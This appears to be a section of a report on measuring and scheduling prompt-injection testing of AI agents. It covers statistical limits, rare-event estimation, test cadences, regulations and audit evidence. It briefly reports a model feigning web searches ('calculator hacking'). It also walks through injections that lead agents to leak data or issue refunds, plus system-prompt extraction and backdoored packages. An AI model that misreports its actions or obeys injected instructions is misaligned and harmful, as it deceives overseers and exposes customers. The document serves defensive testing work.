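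Repeating an attack can also work when the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, a difference that did not show up with one answer per request. These requests were openly harmful, not injections, but an agent that samples its output could likewise ignore the kettle email's instructions in 50 sessions and follow them in the next.

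### Near-duplicate attempts

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. If the company's testers write 30 attacks and have a language model reword each one into 10 versions, the resulting 300 attempts give much less evidence than 300 unrelated attacks would.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group. Each attempt counts in full if r is 0, but if r is 1, the versions in a group all succeed or all fail, so the whole group counts as one attempt. With 300 attempts in groups of 10 and r = 0.5, the effective number is 300/5.5, or about 55. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

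Writing more versions of the same attacks adds little. With 30 groups and r = 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 60, however many versions the testers add. If they write 1,000 versions of a single attack, the effective number is about 2. Adding 30 new techniques would double the effective number, which is another reason to report results by technique.

This is only a rough guide, because statisticians derived the correction for the uncertainty of an average, and it is less exact for a result of zero. The beta-binomial model, a common way to describe grouped results, gives a limit of about 3.4% for the same 300 attempts and the same r. More seriously, nobody can estimate r from a clean test, because when every attempt fails, no variation shows which attempts tend to succeed together. The company would have to estimate r from an earlier version, or from the deliberately weakened copy it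 uses to check its automated attacker, and hope that the value also applies to the version it is testing.

Published results need the same caution. Anthropic's clean browser result for Opus 5 came from 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between attempts in the same scenario, it would be about 1.3%, and if the ten attempts always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2.3%. Any of these would be a good result for an agent that reads the open web, but the highest limit is ten times the lowest.

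### Noticing that a new version is worse

A company also tests for regressions, which are changes that make the system easier to hijack. Detecting one usually takes more attempts than people expect, because testers must distinguish two small rates that both vary by chance.

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against the current version, and the company wants to notice if a new version raises the rate to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size (the power). The number of independent attempts it needs against each version is approximately

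n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. With p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 3%, this gives just over 760, and a slightly more exact version gives about 770. With only 300 attempts per version, the company would notice the tripling about four times in ten. It would need about 2,300 attempts per version to detect an increase from 1% to 2%, but only about 280 to detect one from 1% to 5%.

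Running the same fixed suite against both versions usually reduces the number of attempts needed, because the company can compare results case by case and neither version faces harder attacks. Near-duplicate attacks in the suite increase the number needed. The calculation is only for judging whether the rate has risen. If one attempt gets the system to send a fictitious customer's address to the tester, the company has a finding to fix, whether or not the difference between versions is statistically significant.

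### What more attempts cannot fix

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, on a system like the one they tested. If they send the same kettle email 10,000 times and the agent never obeys it, they can be confident that this email rarely works in this setting. But they have learned little about a differently worded email and almost nothing about an instruction in a delivery note.

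Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most harmful paraphrase of that request, it was 19%. Even a million clean tests of the original wording would not have revealed the risk from that paraphrase.

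Nasr and colleagues showed that test results also depend on the attacker. After a clean result on a fixed suite, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often more attacks of the same kind would succeed. There is no such limit for an attacker who studies the defence, and the PIPETTE experiment shows that even a large collection of attacks can omit techniques that work.

The test environment is another source of error that a larger sample can't reduce. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it has searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after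 release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A company that tests a copy of its agent with different tools or permissions could make a similar mistake, and running more attempts would make it more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

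### Estimating rates too low to sample directly

Direct testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that reliably estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may take around a million samples. The invented company could ignore a rate that low, since with 1,000 attempts a month it would see about one hijack every eight years, but a developer whose model answers billions of messages a day could not.

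Attack searches can show that a failure exists, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not establish its probability. To estimate that probability, several recent methods make failures more common in a controlled way and then correct for the increase.

Importance sampling does this by drawing responses from an altered model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to produce it:

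estimate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the responses x that fail

Let p(x) be the probability of response x under the real model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are failures, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the real one. The real model's estimated failure rate is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%.

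Angell and colleagues shifted their models' internal activations towards harmful answers. They matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. They tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most verifiable setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still coarse. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile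 error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Their larger model, Gemma-2, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

Importance sampling can fail badly when the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method that also extrapolates. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse the change, continuing past the pre-training probabilities until failures are common. They count failures there, use the token probabilities of the failed responses to estimate how fast the failure rate is changing, and extrapolate in a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, including some rates of a few in 100,000. In one coding task, the altered model produced none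 of the failing programs seen from the real one. Both importance-sampling estimates were below 2% of the directly measured rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. But on the same task, the extrapolated estimate for a version from earlier in the safety training was five times the measured rate. The evidence comes only from short code written by versions of Qwen3-8B.

Other methods don't need an altered model. Liu and colleagues pause generation at intervals, copy partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original probability, so the estimate is correct on average even if the method copies unpromising responses, though it becomes less precise. The method uses the model's internal signals to choose which responses to copy, which again excludes most outside testers.

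In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes children's stories. The rare outcome was a story that was very hard to read. They repeatedly cut off a story partway, let the model write a new ending, and favoured versions closer to the rare outcome, then corrected for that preference. They reached outputs far rarer than any in 4.2 million direct samples, though they say the most extreme estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

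For a company that rents its model through an API, the most relevant method is the one that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needs only prompts and responses, and it breaks one rare event into several more common ones. To estimate how often Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens, they started with 1,000 random prompts and found the length that the longest 10% of responses exceeded, which was 878 tokens. They generated new prompts that also passed that length and found that the top 10% of those exceeded 1,719 tokens. The next threshold was 8,118, and about a third of the prompts that passed it reached 20,000. Multiplying the stages gives

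0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 evaluations. However, the rate depends on how the researchers generate the random prompts. When they used a different small model to define the prompts, some estimates for other models changed by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They confirmed the method's accuracy only for rates they could also measure directly.

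None of these studies measured prompt injection against an agent with tools. Eshra and colleagues' method also relies on a score that rises gradually, such as response length, but a hijack either happens or doesn't. To use the method, the company would need a measure of how close each failed attempt came to succeeding, and it might not have one.

It would also have to decide which attacks the rate describes. Angell and colleagues used risk estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the highest risks among the rest, with good results. But they split the set at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. An attacker's new email to the support mailbox need not come from the same distribution as the company's test set.

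## Setting the testing schedule

A company may keep quoting a test result for months while its developers change the system and attackers change their methods. The testing schedule limits how out of date the result can get.

### Calendar, change-triggered and continuous testing

With a calendar cadence, the company tests on fixed dates, such as the first week of each quarter. This suits work that people have to book in advance, such as two weeks with a human red team, and a manager can easily see when a test is late. But the dates don't depend on when the system changes. If the company gives its support agent a refund tool the day after the January test, the agent can pay refunds for almost three months before testers try to abuse the tool.

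On a change-triggered schedule, testers run a test whenever someone changes the system, ideally before the change reaches customers. They then test the right version at the right time, provided the company notices every change and nobody labels an important one as minor. The drawback is that an agent nobody changes for a year also goes untested for that year.

"Continuous testing" has no settled meaning. In *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, Stephens, writing for the security-testing vendor HackerOne, describes a repeating loop of finding, confirming, prioritising and fixing weaknesses as models, prompts, tools and permissions change. A script that sends the same thirty phrases every night could be sold more cheaply under the same label. A company that claims to test continuously should say what it runs, how often, and how often it adds new attacks. The daily part will usually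 be a fixed suite, because adaptive attacks take so many more resources to run.

Most companies need a combination. A change should trigger a quick test, and the calendar should guarantee a deep one.

### Changes that make an old result stale

The table lists the changes that should trigger a test, with examples from the invented company.

| Change | Example | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|---|
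| Model version | The company moves to its supplier's newer model | Attacks that failed on the old model may work on the new one |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | A new line tells the agent to follow any procedure it finds in a customer's file | An attacker's false procedure now has the operator's backing |
| Tools | The agent gets a refund tool | No test case covers a fraudulent refund |
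| Permissions | The agent can email any address, not only the customer's | The same hijack can now send data to a stranger |
| Data sources | The agent starts reading product reviews | Attackers have a new channel |
| Filters | Staff loosen a filter after complaints about false alarms | Attacks that the filter used to stop now reach the model |
| Silent change by a supplier | The supplier updates a model without changing its name | Any of the above may apply, but the company's change log shows nothing |

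Changes intended as safeguards also need testing. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor that involved an allowlist, a list of commands the agent may run without asking. An attacker who poisoned the agent's working environment could make those commands do something else, and the allowlist made the attack easier by approving them automatically.

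The company can detect most changes in the table by comparing today's configuration with the one it last tested. To do this, it needs a record of the configuration, including the prompt, which staff can often edit without a software release. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model settings. An automatic comparison is safer than asking the person who made the change whether it was significant, because that person usually wants to release it.

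Unannounced changes are harder to plan tests around. Where a supplier offers dated model versions, the company should request one by its exact name rather than a general name that always leads to the latest version. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned APIs and preview access so that their customers can evaluate a change before it arrives. Even with a fixed model version, the supplier may change its filters, which can provide much of the protection, as they did in Anthropic's browser tests.

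The company can also send the live configuration the same small set of attacks every day and watch for a change in the results. One hundred attempts a day make 700 a week, slightly fewer than the roughly 770 needed for a good chance of noticing a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3%. If the company checks for a rise every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, which is tolerable if someone is available to investigate them.

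Outside tools can change too. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to an email service. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that sent data out. A thorough test of the fifteenth version would have given no warning about the next one. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The compromised version was available for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. No realistic testing schedule would catch a version available so briefly, and injection tests don't check for malicious code anyway. Companies need other controls, such as installing only the exact package versions they have checked.

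### How much of the time an untested version is live

Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of c per day, and the company tests every T days. If the last test was s days ago, the chance that at least one change has arrived since then is

1 − e^(−cs)

Averaging this over every moment between one test and the next gives the share of time that an untested version is live:

untested share = 1 − (1 − e^(−cT)) / (cT)

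If the invented company changes its agent every 14 days on average, c is 1/14. With a test every 90 days, cT is about 6.4 and the untested share is about 85%. The company could truthfully report quarterly testing even though its customers spent most of the year using untested versions.

| Schedule | Untested share, one change a fortnight | Untested share, one change every eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
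| Yearly | 96% | 85% |
| Every 90 days | 85% | 50% |
| Every 30 days | 59% | 23% |
| Weekly | 21% | 6% |
| One day after each change | At most 7% | At most 2% |

The last row is a maximum because two changes on the same day create only one day of untested time. If the company tests each change before release and nothing else changes, the share is zero.

The formula relies on assumptions that are not quite true: changes are independent and arrive at a constant average rate, every change makes the old result stale, and each test instantly covers the version then in use. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably doesn't affect security, so the second column of percentages counts only one change in four. An untested version is also not necessarily vulnerable, since it may be safer than the one before it.

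In practice, changes often come in groups, which lowers the untested share. If the company released the same number of changes in pairs, once every four weeks on average, the untested share with 90-day tests would fall from 85% to about 70%.

The time a test takes has the opposite effect. If a red team spends two weeks attacking a copy of the agent while developers keep changing the live version, there is only a 37% chance that the version it attacked is still live when the results arrive. The untested share for a 90-day schedule, counted from when the results arrive, is about 94%. The company can avoid this by freezing changes during the test or by running the fixed suite on everything that has changed since the red team's copy was made.

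Silent changes weaken the change-triggered schedule in particular, because a silent change goes untested until a visible one triggers a test. If one change in five is silent and the total stays at one a fortnight, the untested share when testing one day after each visible change rises from 7% to about 24%. Adding a weekly test lowers it to about 9%.

### How fast agent software changes

Some agent software changes more often than once a fortnight. Of the 53 projects in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a report by the security community OWASP, seven released updates at least daily, according to Help Net Security. The fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one release every eight hours over the period OWASP tracked. The figures come from a snapshot of GitHub data taken in April 2026, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*.

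If a company automatically installed a release every eight hours on average and tested once a day, the formula gives an untested share of about 68%. With weekly tests, the share would be about 95%. The company could keep up only by running an automatic test before each installation.

OWASP chose prominent open-source agent projects, and 28 of the 53 are coding agents, which tend to develop quickly, so the projects are not a representative sample of what companies run. A release also doesn't change a company's system until the company chooses to install it. The invented company could collect a week's releases, test them together and install them on Monday.

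Delaying updates is risky, though, because some releases fix security holes. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had roughly one release a day and already had 22 published vulnerabilities. A company that delayed every update by a month for thorough testing could spend that month exposed to a publicly known vulnerability. A fixed test suite that finishes within an hour or two is better, so that testing does not delay an urgent fix.

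### Why an unchanged system needs a calendar minimum

Suppose the company stops changing its agent in January after the agent passes a deep test, and in April researchers publish a new way of disguising instructions. The agent still resists January's attacks as well as before, but the next real attack is more likely to work. Since the company's log shows no changes that would trigger another test, only a scheduled date would trigger one.

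PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, sets an objective for external penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system from outside. The objective, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*, is that companies should test often enough to address new attacks and to ensure that significant changes do not introduce unknown vulnerabilities. New attacks are a reason to test even when the system has not changed significantly.

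The invented company can estimate how many more hijacks it would suffer with a longer interval between tests. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 monthly attempts against it start to use the new technique and 20% of those succeed, causing 10 extra hijacks a month. If the technique appears at a random point between tests, the next test will be half an interval away on average. The company would therefore suffer about 15 extra hijacks before testing for the technique if it ran a deep test every 90 days, compared with about 60 if it tested yearly. This assumes that the next test finds the weakness, that the company fixes it at once, and that its monitoring doesn't catch the attacks first. The 5% and 20% are invented, and a company would have to guess its own figures, so it could use this calculation to compare two intervals but not to identify a correct one.

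A useful rule would require testers to attack the agent at least once every 90 days with techniques that were not in the previous test, so rerunning January's suite in April would not be enough.

### What current rules and guidance require

The clearest binding testing intervals come from general security rules that do not mention prompt injection. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), applies to financial firms. Under Article 24, reproduced in Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*, all but the smallest firms must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. They must also have a way to confirm that they have fully addressed every weakness the tests reveal.

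DORA also requires some firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers against live systems. The requirement applies to significant financial firms, according to FMA's *DORA*, a summary by Austria's financial regulator. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* shows that a regulator may ask a firm to test more or less often. Advisera's *Article 10* shows that a further regulation under DORA requires automated vulnerability scans at least weekly on the assets that support critical or important functions.

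A bank whose support agent serves a critical function would presumably have to include it in the yearly tests. But the rule requires only "appropriate tests", so a bank might claim that an ordinary penetration test is enough. The weekly scans are even less relevant to injection, because a typical scanner looks for outdated software and known flaws and would not send the agent a customer message containing injected instructions.

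Companies that handle card data must follow PCI DSS under their contracts, not directly by law. It requires external penetration tests at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* gives the same schedule for tests from inside the network. Service providers must also test the barriers that separate card data from other systems at least every six months, according to PCI SSC's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. If the support agent's refund tool reaches the card-payment system, the company should check whether these rules cover the agent. Even if they don't, the company could still test the agent at least once a year and after any significant change.

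For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act places testing duties on model providers and limits the security and evaluation duties to models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those providers a way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. They also reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months after the model reaches the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. This review covers the framework and is not a prompt injection test.

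According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of this sets a testing date for the invented company, which only rents a model, but the company can borrow the idea of separate triggers for light and full evaluations. That idea also appears in a template framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

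Standards and certification schemes for AI systems come closer to what the company needs, but they bind only organisations that adopt them or whose customers demand them. The ETSI standard requires system operators, the organisations that deploy an AI system, to test it before deployment. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The invented company is probably both an operator and a developer, because ETSI counts anyone who adapts an AI system as a developer. The standard does not set a testing interval.

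In a draft manual, the certification body HITRUST requires organisations seeking its AI security certification to assess a system's security at least annually and before deploying new models or new or significantly modified infrastructure. A new refund tool or a rewritten system prompt doesn't clearly count as a new model or an infrastructure change, so a company could follow the rule and still deploy the changes most likely to matter for prompt injection without first assessing them.

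AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, has the shortest interval. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires third-party tests at least every three months and includes an adversarial testing requirement among its security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least every 12 months, with further assessments when significant changes occur or risks emerge. A yearly audit does not replace testing, because an auditor may only check that tests took place.

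General advice is even less specific. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its older guidance on continuous monitoring let each organisation decide how often to test or monitor, according to risk. OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks to language-model applications recommended regular penetration testing against prompt injection without defining "regular". OWASP (2026) published a new edition in September, so a testing policy that refers to the 2025 edition needs updating.

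The invented company therefore can't justify quarterly testing by citing a law. A yearly test would meet most of the calendar intervals above, but if it were the only test, an untested version would be live 96% of the time.

### A schedule for three systems

A company with several systems can't test all of them as often as the most dangerous one. Help Net Security describes a simple way to rank them, using what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A single injection can turn an agent with all three properties into a tool for stealing data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have at most two of them without human approval.

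Suppose the invented company has three systems. An internal summariser condenses staff documents and outside reports for employees. It has private data and some untrusted content, but it can't send anything out as long as the summary window doesn't load images from outside addresses. Loading such an image could leak data through its web address. A public chatbot answers questions from published help pages and has no private data. The support agent, now with its refund tool, has all three properties.

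The intervals below are invented too, and they reflect judgements about this company's risks and budget, not an industry standard.

| | Internal summariser | Public chatbot | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that trigger the fixed suite | New model, document source or output feature | New model, prompt, data source or filter | Every change in the earlier table |
| Fixed suite without a known change | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
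| Short adaptive attack | New model | New model or data source | New model, tool, data source or permission |
| Deep test | Yearly | Every six months | Every 90 days, and before a new tool or wider permission goes live |
| New techniques added to the suite | Every six months | Every three months | Monthly |
| Deadline for fixing and retesting a finding | 30 days | 14 days | 2 days, with the affected tool switched off until then |
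| Result that blocks a release | An injection makes a summary omit or invent an important fact | An injection in a help page puts a fraudulent link or payment address in a reply | An injection causes an email, refund or address change |

The company's existing release limit also applies to all three systems. It allows the joint score for security and usefulness to drop by at most two percentage points. A missing test result counts as a failure, because otherwise a developer could get a release approved by letting the test crash.

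The tester should retest a fix with more than the attack that exposed the problem. If the company responds to the kettle email by blocking the phrase "recall desk", the original attack will fail, but a version that mentions a "returns team" will succeed. A better retest for the support agent would include 200 repeats of the original attack, 20 rewordings, and the same technique tried through the delivery note, to check whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the attack by email.

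If someone is already exploiting a weakness, delaying the repair for a full red team would leave customers exposed. The company could release a security fix after running only the fixed suite, provided the adaptive test follows within a day. It should not let ordinary features through under this exception, or developers will soon label them as security fixes to avoid the wait.

The company could also change the agent so that it needs less testing. If staff had to approve every refund and every email to an address not on the customer's record, a hijack would do less damage, and the company might reasonably run the deep test every six months. Approval only reduces the damage if staff read what they approve, and someone who approves 400 refunds a day probably doesn't.

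### How the schedule fails

The deep test is the easiest part of the schedule to postpone. Suppose the support agent's deep test is due on 1 April, two weeks after the planned launch of a new loyalty-points tool. The launch slips, and the product team asks the testers to wait so that they can include the tool. In July, the red team is busy with another system. In October, nobody wants to freeze changes just before the Christmas rush. By 31 December, the agent has passed the daily suite 275 times since the missed date, which made each delay look harmless. The company can truthfully say in its annual report that it tests daily, but it hasn't tested the agent against a new kind of attack all year.

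An expiry date might have prevented this. A reminder would not have, because everyone knew that the test was late. The company could decide that a deep test is valid for 90 days and that a manager outside the product team may extend it once, by 14 days. After that, the release system would block everything except security fixes, and staff would have to approve every refund until the test was complete, so a delay would affect the product team immediately. The company should count the 90 days from the date the last test finished, since a test that is always in progress would otherwise never expire.

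An outdated test suite can be hard to notice because the tests still run on time and the results improve. For example, 12 of a suite's 200 attacks might succeed in January, and none by June, after staff have fixed those weaknesses. The supplier's next model may also do well because its developer trained it against the same public attacks. The suite can still catch a release that reopens an old weakness, but by the following January, passing every test shows only that the agent resists attacks at least a year old.

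The company can record when it added each attack, so that anyone using the suite can see how old the newest one is. It should keep a fixed core of attacks for comparing versions and regularly add new techniques to the rest of the suite. Whenever it adds attacks, it should run them against both the current version and the next one. Otherwise, the new attacks could raise the success rate on their own, and developers would waste time looking for a regression in the new release.

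## Checking whether deployed systems have been tested

A testing schedule shows only what a company plans to test. To find out which systems have been tested, someone has to compare the test records with all the systems that are live today, including any missing from the schedule.

### Four indicators

Suppose the invented company has added language-model tools since it drew up its schedule and now lists 20 live systems. A system, including a pilot, counts as live if it handles real customers' requests or real company data. The table gives four indicators for the last day of the quarter.

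| Indicator | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Interval coverage | Live systems with a completed test within the interval / all live systems | 16/20 = 80% |
| Version coverage | Live systems with a completed test of the version now running / all live systems | 6/20 = 30% |
| Adaptive-test age | Today's date − date when the system's last full adaptive test finished | Median 60 days for 12 systems; the other 8 have never had one |
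| Retest rate | Findings fixed and confirmed by a retest / findings whose deadline has passed | 18/40 = 45% |

Ten of the 16 tested systems changed after their tests, which accounts for the drop from 80% to 30%. The company could truthfully report either figure, but version coverage is more informative because an old result may not hold for a new version. Version coverage can be low even when testers meet their dates. By the earlier calculation, a system that changes every two weeks and is tested every 90 days runs a tested version only about 15% of the time.

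A system counts toward coverage once it has been tested, even if testers hijacked it on every attempt, so the company also needs to report attack success rates.

A system counts towards coverage even if it has only had a ten-minute run of the fixed suite, so the company also needs to track the time since each system's last full adaptive test. The support agent whose deep test was postponed would have counted as tested all year, although by 31 December its last full adaptive test was about a year old. The company should list this age for each system and set a minimum size for the test, such as 100 attempts per scenario, so that a five-minute run doesn't reset the age to zero.

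For the retest rate, suppose staff marked 30 of the 40 overdue findings as fixed. Testers repeated the attacks on 20 of those, and two still worked. The company has therefore confirmed fixes for 18 of the 40 findings, or 45%, though it could say it had fixed 75%. Findings that a manager has accepted the risk of leaving unfixed stay in the denominator, since the weakness is still there.

All four indicators treat every system the same. The 80% could include a tool that translates canteen menus and leave out the support agent. That risk is greater if managers treat the figure as a target. The company should report separately on agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. It should also record which channels each test covered, because an agent counts as tested even if testers tried only the chat window.

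### Systems missing from the list

Suppose staff search invoices, login records and network traffic and find five more live systems, none of which has a test record. Interval coverage falls to 16/25, or 64%, and version coverage to 6/25, or 24%. If nobody has tested the unlisted systems, the correction is

true coverage = reported coverage × (listed systems / all live systems)

The search also gives a rough estimate of how many systems remain unknown. Suppose the list has 20 live systems, and the search finds 20, of which 15 are on the list. If the list holds the same three-quarters share of all the company's systems, the total is 20/0.75, or about 27. The list and the search together cover 25, so about two remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that listed and unlisted systems are equally easy to find, which is optimistic. A large purchase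 usually gets onto the list and leaves an invoice, but a free tool that one employee connected to a mailbox may be unlisted and have no invoice, so the real total is probably higher.

Many companies admit to gaps of this kind. In a HackerOne (2026) survey of security leaders at large companies, only 55% said they fully tracked unsanctioned AI use. According to Stephens, 33% tracked it partly and 10% informally. The 55% may be too high, because someone who has missed a system will still believe the tracking is complete.

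Suppliers can also introduce unlisted systems. In the same survey, 66% of respondents had AI embedded in software they bought as a service, where a supplier can add a feature in an ordinary update. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, now expects the firms it supervises to keep an inventory of their AI tools and how they use them. Many companies would have little to build such an inventory on. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK government's official survey, found that 29% of businesses, and 70% of large ones, had a list of their critical assets of any kind.

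### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, such as an internal auditor or a customer's security team, should start with a live system and look for its test report. Starting with the reports is easier but would miss untested systems, which have no reports.

| Evidence | What the reviewer checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Whether the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and filters match the live system | Testers attacked a copy without the refund tool |
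| Attack set and its date | Which channels and techniques it covers, and when testers added the newest | Every attack is more than a year old |
| Number of attempts | How high the true success rate could still be | No hijacks in 20 attempts, which leaves a limit of about 14% |
| Success criterion | Whether the testers fixed it before the test | The plan counted tool calls, but the report counts only emails that arrived |
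| Raw results | Whether a recount from the transcripts and tool logs gives the reported total | Failed runs appear as failed attacks |
| Exceptions | What the testers left out, why, and who approved it | They excluded the support mailbox because it was "out of scope" |
| Retests | Which version passed, and against which attacks | Staff closed a finding after editing the prompt, and nobody repeated the attack |

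Raw results are the most tedious of these to check, but a summary can hide serious errors. Suppose a report lists no hijacks in 300 attempts, but according to the logs, 120 runs timed out before the agent had read the email. Only 180 attempts tested the agent, so the 95% upper limit on the hijack rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

Sampling, which auditors often use, works poorly with so few records. If 4 of the company's 16 test records had no raw results behind them, a random sample of five would miss all four about 18% of the time, so the reviewer might as well check all 16. The reviewer should also pick 20 saved attacks and watch staff run them against the current version. The outcomes will vary a little, but if the report gave a 2% success rate for those attacks and six of the 20 work, the company should explain the difference.

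A supplier may refuse to hand over its transcripts because they contain working attacks. That concern is reasonable, but the supplier can still let the reviewer read them on its premises. The customer needs to secure the right to this access in the contract, and APRA found limited evidence that contracts included specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification.

### What a certificate or policy leaves unproved

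A policy that requires quarterly tests does not show that anyone ran them. A certificate is better evidence because an outsider has usually examined something, but that may not include the agent's behaviour. SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers offer to customers, contain an auditor's opinion on a company's general security controls. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates confirm that an organisation has a management system for AI. A supplier could hold both even if nobody had ever tested its agent with a prompt injection.

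*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) opens with a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant passes a security review because the vendor has the right certificates and a few test prompts go well. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt in a casual conversation. This could happen even if all the certificates were genuine.

A certificate's scope can be quite specific. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. These controls are useful for the computers around an agent, but a company could have all five in place and still lose customer data to the kettle email. A "Plus" version adds an external technical assessment. In the government survey, 35% of large businesses reported holding the basic certificate and 12% the Plus version, so a buyer should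 ask which one a supplier means.

Customers may learn little from the disclosure of a penetration test. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found several compliance certifications for HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. They also found the name of a firm that had carried out a penetration test, but no description of its method or results. A customer could not learn from this information whether the testers tried prompt injection or how often it worked.

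Buyers often don't ask vendors for proof of security testing. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 450 security professionals by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. In the survey, 75% ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing. APRA found that boards of large financial firms similarly relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries.

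### What agent developers disclose

The index by Staufer and colleagues is the best independent evidence on what a buyer can find out. They documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. They left 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact empty.

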